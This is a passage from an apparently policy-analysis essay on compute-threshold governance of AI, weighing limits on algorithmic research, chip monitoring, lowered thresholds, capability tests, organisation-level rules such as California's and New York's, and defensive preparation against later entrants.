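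The two findings are compatible because researchers could go on making inventions with small experiments while the largest savings stayed out of reach. A cap's effectiveness depends on how much compute those inventions would save. Nobody has observed AI research under a cap, so governments would have to decide on research limits without good evidence.

Existing models would also help people make progress below the cap. The models on the market in 2026 are stronger than anything a developer could train from scratch with 10^24 FLOP, and distilling them takes little compute. Distillation should mainly bring small models closer to abilities that already exist, which the draft assumes are not catastrophic. AI agents that do research are a bigger problem, since they could look for better algorithms without a large training run.

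### Objections to limiting research

Enforcement would be difficult because a new training method may need only a few people and a small cluster, whereas a large data centre needs a building and a power supply that inspectors can find. *The Closing Window* suggests that governments keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. It notes that few people can advance the frontier, so a state might have trouble recruiting them unnoticed for a secret programme. But researchers could move to a country that refuses to take part, and states may be no more willing to open classified research programmes to rivals than they are to open military data centres. Monitoring researchers would also achieve little if AI systems did the research.

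How much states give up by restricting AI training depends on how well monitoring works. If they trust the devices that check what chips are doing, they can keep using existing AI while training remains restricted. Otherwise, they may have to switch chips off and let rivals inspect them, and people would also lose the benefits of the AI they already use. That loss would grow as companies and public services come to rely on AI.

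Limits on research also conflict with scientific freedom. *The Closing Window* would restrict only work that increases general AI capabilities, but it leaves the scope open, and such work would be hard to separate from other research. A better optimiser, for example, can speed up the training of a medical image classifier as well as a language model. A ban would stop some harmless and useful work, and officials would have to judge the uses of a method before anyone had tried it.

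The case for acting anyway is that knowledge can't be taken back. *The Closing Window* rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of chips as only difficult to reverse. Waiting for clear evidence of danger could therefore mean acting after the methods are public. But acting early means governments would have to impose the most intrusive part of the agreement while the evidence for it is weakest. *The Closing Window* recommends tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated and developing ways to monitor data centres, so that governments can still impose a cap later, but it doesn't recommend research limits now.

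### Lower thresholds, capability tests and defences

Regulators could keep lowering a threshold so that it tracks a fixed level of capability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a worldwide pause, acknowledges that better methods would soon make any fixed number out of date, and recommends giving regulators the power to change it quickly. But each reduction brings more people under the rule. Anyone who can rent 16 H100s for about three weeks can reach 10^22 FLOP, so with a threshold that low, regulators would have to supervise far more than a few companies. Lowering the threshold is therefore practical for a few years at most, unless software progress turns out to be slow.

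Capability tests avoid the problem of counting operations. They can identify a distilled or heavily post-trained model as dangerous however little compute it took, and Article 51 already allows the Commission to classify models this way. But a regulator has to know that a model exists before testing it, and can test it only after at least part of its training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds that tests for known dangers can miss unknown ones. California's law directs officials who review its definitions to prefer ones that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Compute thresholds are easier to apply before training than capability tests are, so tests work best as a second step for models flagged by a compute filter, and for any others that raise concern.

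Epoch AI also suggests regulating organisations instead of individual models. A rule for companies that spend heavily on AI would cover everything they build, including small distilled models and systems that only their own staff use. California and New York have partly adopted this approach. Their strictest duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million that also have a model above 10^26 operations. New York originally measured company size by compute spending, but Cooley notes that the amendments switched to revenue. A well-funded start-up with little revenue can therefore avoid the strictest duties even if it has a very large model. Rules of this kind suit governments that want to supervise the leading companies, but they don't cover a small group that reaches the same capability some years later.

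For that group, the remaining option is to prepare. In the worked example, the mid-sized company reaches the dangerous capability two to four years after the leader. Pilz and colleagues want governments to require large developers to test their models for such capabilities and share what they find, so that others can use this time to prepare. The leader's stronger models can also help, for example by finding and fixing software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. Even if its models stopped improving, the leader could run many more copies than an attacker could.

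This works only where defenders can use better AI. Defenders with an excellent protein model may still not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a worse one. Where a capability favours attackers this heavily, Pilz and colleagues advise governments to develop ways of restricting its spread in advance.
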